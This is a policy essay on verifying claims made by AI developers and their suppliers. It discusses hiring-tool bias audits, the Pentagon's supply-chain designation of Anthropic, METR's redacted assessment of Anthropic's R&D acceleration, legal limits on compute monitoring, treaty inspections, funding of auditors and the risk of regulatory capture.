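A shared trail needs every firm to take part, and hiring software gives an idea of what happens when firms have no duty to do so. Employers often combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking model and a job site's applicant data. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews the research and the law on bias in such systems. It does not measure how vendors use applicants' data, but the obstacles it describes would also block an employer that tried to find out.

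Employers usually receive a short summary of a vendor's system and cannot inspect its algorithms, although the law often holds employers responsible for the results. Vendors see little of how employers use the product. Job sites hold applicant data that an audit would need but have no obligation to share it. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single firm would see enough to audit the combined system even if all the firms cooperated, which is a reason to give one auditor access to several firms.

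New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The law puts the duty on employers and lets vendors decline to take part by citing trade secrets. One study found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because employers have some freedom to decide whether their tool falls under it, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Another study examined 116 audits that employers had filed and found that many had missing demographic data and unclear methods.

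Relying on an audit for a year also assumes that the product stays the same. Vendors retrain their models and employers adjust their cut-off scores during that time, and the law does not specify which changes require a new audit. A vendor could pass an honest audit in January and start training on applicants' CVs in February.

### A customer that refuses the restriction

Vendors can refuse an audit, and a powerful customer can refuse to make the promise. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave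 Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

Anthropic refused, saying it could not "in good conscience" accept. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also cancelled a $200 million contract and made a deal with OpenAI.

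Anthropic probably could not have checked whether the Pentagon kept to the restrictions. It told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was responding to the charge that it could sabotage military systems, but if it could not see into a classified network, it also could not detect a breach of its terms there. Microsoft, by contrast, could at least check its own billing records and switch off a subscription.

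The restrictions could still have had some effect. Government lawyers might have advised against a use that broke the contract, and a whistleblower would have had a written rule to point to. Training a model to refuse certain tasks can also enforce a limit where the developer receives no logs. The court cited tasks Claude had refused to do for the government, although Anthropic later resolved those cases, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

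Two courts have ruled differently under different statutes. In August 2026, a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, a developer that asked for usage logs from a classified network would probably seem a greater risk.

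Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

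While the ruling stands, the designation can lead contractors to search their supply chains for Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors and subcontractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify and report where they use these products for government work, even indirectly, and may also have to stop. A contractor that bought a document tool from a reseller would have to ask which model the tool runs on, and the reseller might have to ask someone else.

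## How much secrecy, privacy and national control would such audits override?

An auditor with rights over every firm in the chain could question each one directly instead of relying on one company to question the next. In Alder's case, the auditor would also see how Alder trains its models, what the data vendor pays for transcripts and who the reseller's other customers are. All three firms could object, and so could customers with files on the machines and the governments of the countries where the machines are located.

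### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Developers have good reason to guard their training records, because the records show which methods worked. A competitor that obtained them could save months of research. If a government orders audits to keep AI development at a manageable pace, a leak could instead speed it up. An auditor who works for several developers would also hold secrets from all of them.

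METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic's records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what it saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

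METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, so the public statement was correct on that measure but still misleading. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25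 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued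 that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks METR worries about worse.

That reason is plausible, but the redactions would also have suited a company two weeks away from selling shares to the public. A reader can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether METR's findings depended on it, which it had not always been able to do. In a pilot earlier in the year, companies could drop out without any announcement, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

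### Access for an auditor, proof for the public

METR saw the evidence and gave the public its judgement of it. Infobae reports that METR acknowledges readers have to rely on that judgement more than is ideal. Giving METR more access would have made its judgement better informed, but no easier for anyone else to check.

An auditor can sometimes also vouch for the redactions. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. A second auditor with the same access could reduce the reliance on METR. METR could also publish a hash of its full report. If Anthropic released the report in three years, when its methods were out of date, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

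Claims about compute should need fewer redactions than METR's question did, because explaining why research is speeding up comes close to explaining how to speed it up. An auditor who reports that none of Alder's runs passed 10^26 operations, and that the unaccounted-for compute was too small for a run that large, tells competitors almost nothing about Alder's methods. The auditor could publish that result in full, though the public would still have to trust the auditor.

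Audits could still leak confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, listed in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor could limit the damage from a break-in by reading records on the company's premises and taking away only conclusions.

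### Usage totals and encrypted files

Cloud customers also have a privacy objection. A hospital that stores patient records with Alder's cloud provider has given no reason for an inspection, but a government that could search another customer's files for evidence of AI training could search the hospital's too.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines what the US Constitution would let the government demand from cloud providers. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Lu finds that both leave room for rules requiring providers to report how much compute a customer used, but are serious obstacles to rules that reach the customer's encrypted data.

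Usage totals fall under the third-party doctrine in US law, which holds that people who voluntarily give information to a company usually cannot expect it to stay private from the government. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialed phone numbers, which the telephone company records for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way. A duty to report them would probably also survive a First Amendment challenge, because the information is factual and uncontroversial and providers already collect it.

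Encrypted files are different because the customer has taken steps to keep the provider out. Some courts have compared encryption to a locked container. In recent cases about mobile phones, the Supreme Court has also given digital data more protection because there is so much of it and it reveals so much. But the law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which has never prevented the police from trying to read it. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data.

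The Fourth Amendment does not apply when a provider searches for its own reasons, but a provider that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them but not to look for them, so courts have held that companies scanning voluntarily were not government agents. A law that required cloud providers to search training data would be much harder to defend on that ground.

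Those cases also bear on workload classifiers. Two federal appeals courts held that officials went beyond the company's own search by opening files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others allowed officials to open such files. So if a provider's classifier flagged a workload on Alder's chips, officials might still need a warrant to read Alder's code.

Lu's First Amendment argument concerns what a provider would have to say or build. Reporting models that could help with cyberattacks, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, calls for an opinion rather than a measurement. A law requiring a provider to state how much of a customer's compute went to safety research would raise the same problem. Lu argues that making a provider write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech, because courts have treated code as expression. The closest test came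 in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so the question stayed open.

Power and network readings fall somewhere between totals and content. Providers collect them for their own purposes, but a regulator would want them for what they reveal about the work inside a data centre. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search, but it relied mainly on the special protection of the home. Data centres lack that protection, so these readings are probably closer to totals.

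Much of compute accounting could therefore work within these limits. To re-run a training segment or search a dataset, an auditor needs access to content, which requires the developer's consent or a court order. Even for ordinary business records, a law should let the company object before it has to hand them over. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to challenge a request before a neutral decision-maker. These limits don't apply to a private auditor who gets access through a contract and isn't acting for the government.

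### Providers that would inspect their rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also develop AI models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A provider asked to verify its customers' claims would therefore have reasons to go easy on some developers and be strict with others.

Suppose Alder's cloud provider is training a competing model. To check Alder's declaration, the provider would study when the run started, how many chips it used and whether it restarted after a failure. From this it could estimate when Alder will release its next model. The provider already holds much of this information, but a duty to verify would give its staff a reason to analyse it and to demand explanations. A false alarm could also delay Alder's training run during an investigation.

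Heim and colleagues proposed extra outside scrutiny to address the partnership problem. For rivals, it would be better to divide the job. The provider would supply meter readings and invoices, and a body with no stake in any developer would run the classifier and question the customer. To protect its partner, a provider would then have to falsify its bills, which also feed into its own accounts and taxes, and an auditor with access to both firms would have a fair chance of noticing the falsification.

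Seferis and Fist's plan to add up a customer's compute across providers raises an antitrust problem. If cloud companies knew who one another's customers were and how much each customer bought, they could divide the market or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told one another their latest prices, even though they had not agreed on what to charge.

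In 2023, US antitrust agencies withdrew guidance that had created a "safety zone" for some exchanges of information, written originally for health care. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. A compute pool would not have qualified, since it needs recent figures for individual customers.

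Sending the records to a public body solves most of this, as long as the body sends nothing back to the providers except instructions to investigate particular jobs. The companies would then be obeying a reporting law and would not need to agree on anything with each other. If legislators preferred a private clearing house, they could write an exemption, as Congress did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

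### Records held abroad

Alder's logs might be in California, the reseller's invoices in Singapore and the vendor's contracts in France. An American court can order a company to produce records it controls in another country. The CLOUD Act of 2018 makes this explicit for data held by cloud and communications providers. But other countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies from giving certain records to foreign authorities.

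France has had a blocking statute since 1968. It prohibits disclosing commercial information as evidence in foreign proceedings unless the request goes through treaty channels. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that this law did not prevent American judges from ordering French companies to produce documents, so a company under such an order had to break either French or American law. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A request from a private auditor might not need this approval, but other Chinese restrictions on exporting data could still apply.

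Governments can also refuse to admit inspectors, as they may under the EU's financial rules, and they have serious reasons to do so. The same building may train a commercial model and process intelligence data, and an inspector who counts its chips learns how much computing power the country could use in a crisis. A government that admitted inspectors from a rival country would have to assume some of them were spies.

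The threat of losing access to something valuable can persuade a government to allow inspections. For years China did not let American inspectors examine the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those companies' shares if the refusal continued. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the US accounting regulator reported full access for the first time. Advanced chips could provide similar leverage, and the US already makes their sale conditional on information about a data centre's customers. That leverage would shrink as other countries learned to make their own chips.

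### What a treaty would change

Under an international agreement, governments would consent to inspections once, in advance. Each member would have to admit inspectors to the sites the agreement covered and change any blocking law that would prevent inspections. The agreement could also specify what inspectors may see. Bernabei and colleagues want devices on chips to collect only a few facts, such as whether a training run passed a compute threshold, and not the training data.

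The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with several of the objections above. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. In some inspections, the host country can cover equipment or switch off computer screens to protect secrets, but it must then show in another way that it is complying. The US law implementing the treaty provides for a warrant if a company refuses entry. The US Senate also insisted that no sample taken in the United States leave the country for analysis. For AI, inspectors could similarly repeat parts of a training run inside the host country and take home only the result.

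Getting such a treaty would be slow. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the speech that started serious talks. Negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three more years, and it came into force a year later. An AI agency first proposed today would begin work in 2037 if it took as long. Bernabei and colleagues also doubt that countries building new AI industries, such as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, would readily join a system led by the United States, and they expect China to be even harder to bring in.

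Rights in a treaty may also go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government has political consequences, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Routine inspections, which involve no accusation, have been much easier to carry out.

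### Who pays the auditor?

If Alder chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to overlook problems. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most such services to the listed companies they audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence on how to pay auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) arranged for about half the factories in their study to get a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings were subject to surprise checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut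 their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. AI developers could pay a levy into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, which makes it less likely to need any one developer's money, but it still needs developers' permission for access.

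Independence also depends on who can sue the auditor. If an auditor carelessly certified that Alder had not trained on the insurers' text, Alder would have little reason to complain. The insurers would have relied on the certificate, but they have no contract with the auditor, and since the 1930s American courts have been reluctant to make accountants pay outsiders for carelessness. A statute could give auditors a duty to named groups, such as customers and regulators, and cap damages so that small nonprofits could still do audits.

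Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks companies should stay liable for harm under ordinary law even if they meet every new requirement, so a clean audit would not remove a developer's liability.

### Six researchers with Anthropic laptops

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei also wants the law to place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

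In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact specific details and they may dispute the redactions in public. METR is in the third tier, with similar publishing rights and much wider access.

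Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR, according to CNA. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* instead says that Anthropic can remove these from what METR publishes. The difference affects what METR can verify. If METR cannot see customer data, it cannot search a training set for a customer's text, so it could check a promise not to train on that text only indirectly. If the off-limits "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR also cannot use the standard formula for training compute. It would have to estimate compute from chip-hours, with large errors because it has to guess utilisation.

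METR's team of six evaluators is also very small. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Anthropic has about 30,000 internal AI agents, or about 5,000 for each evaluator, so METR will have to sample and decide in advance what it most needs to see.

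The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes another way to organise audits, using four "AI Assurance Levels". It comes from AVERI, an AI auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They indicate how much confidence an audit's result deserves, unlike Anthropic's tiers, which describe what an evaluator may see and publish.

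Close access to a company does not guarantee strong evidence about all of its compute. An evaluator with a desk at Alder could follow an evaluation's output for months and notice when another team trained on it, which a visiting auditor would probably miss. But the same evaluator would learn nothing about chips that Birch rented elsewhere. The evidence for a claim about all of Alder's compute would therefore fall well short of AVERI's highest level, however cooperative Alder's staff were. Reaching that level would also require records from the providers.

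AVERI's approach works only if auditors can define and test each level. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a level awarded in January could mean less by June. Embedded evaluators can adapt more easily, but their work is harder to compare across companies.

### The charge of regulatory capture

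Critics suspect that such rules would serve the companies they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, argues that AI safety organisations share funders, friendships and a history with Anthropic. On this view, compulsory auditing would put Anthropic's associates in charge of its competitors.

METR's record does not fit the claim that Anthropic controls its auditors. METR refuses the company's money, and two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published its finding that the company had understated the acceleration. In May it published a critique of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in response. But people who share a background can share blind spots even if nobody controls them, and Anthropic still chooses its auditors. Under Amodei's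 outline, government agencies or third parties they license would do the testing. If a regulator also assigned the auditors, as in Gujarat, a developer could not pick a sympathetic one for itself or its rivals.

The cost of compulsory audits could also favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in California's law would spare the start-up. It would also exempt a small, well-funded company that trained a very large model, so a legislator might prefer to subsidise that company's audit from the central fund.

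Amodei's position on state law is some evidence that his proposals are not a plan to escape stricter rules. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws. A company that wanted one weak national rule would probably support such a ban.

A regulator that licensed auditors would still have to find people who understand how frontier models are trained, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to work for them. It could require auditors to wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. The wait would also have to apply to the regulator's own staff, and the government would probably have to pay them far more than it usually pays inspectors.
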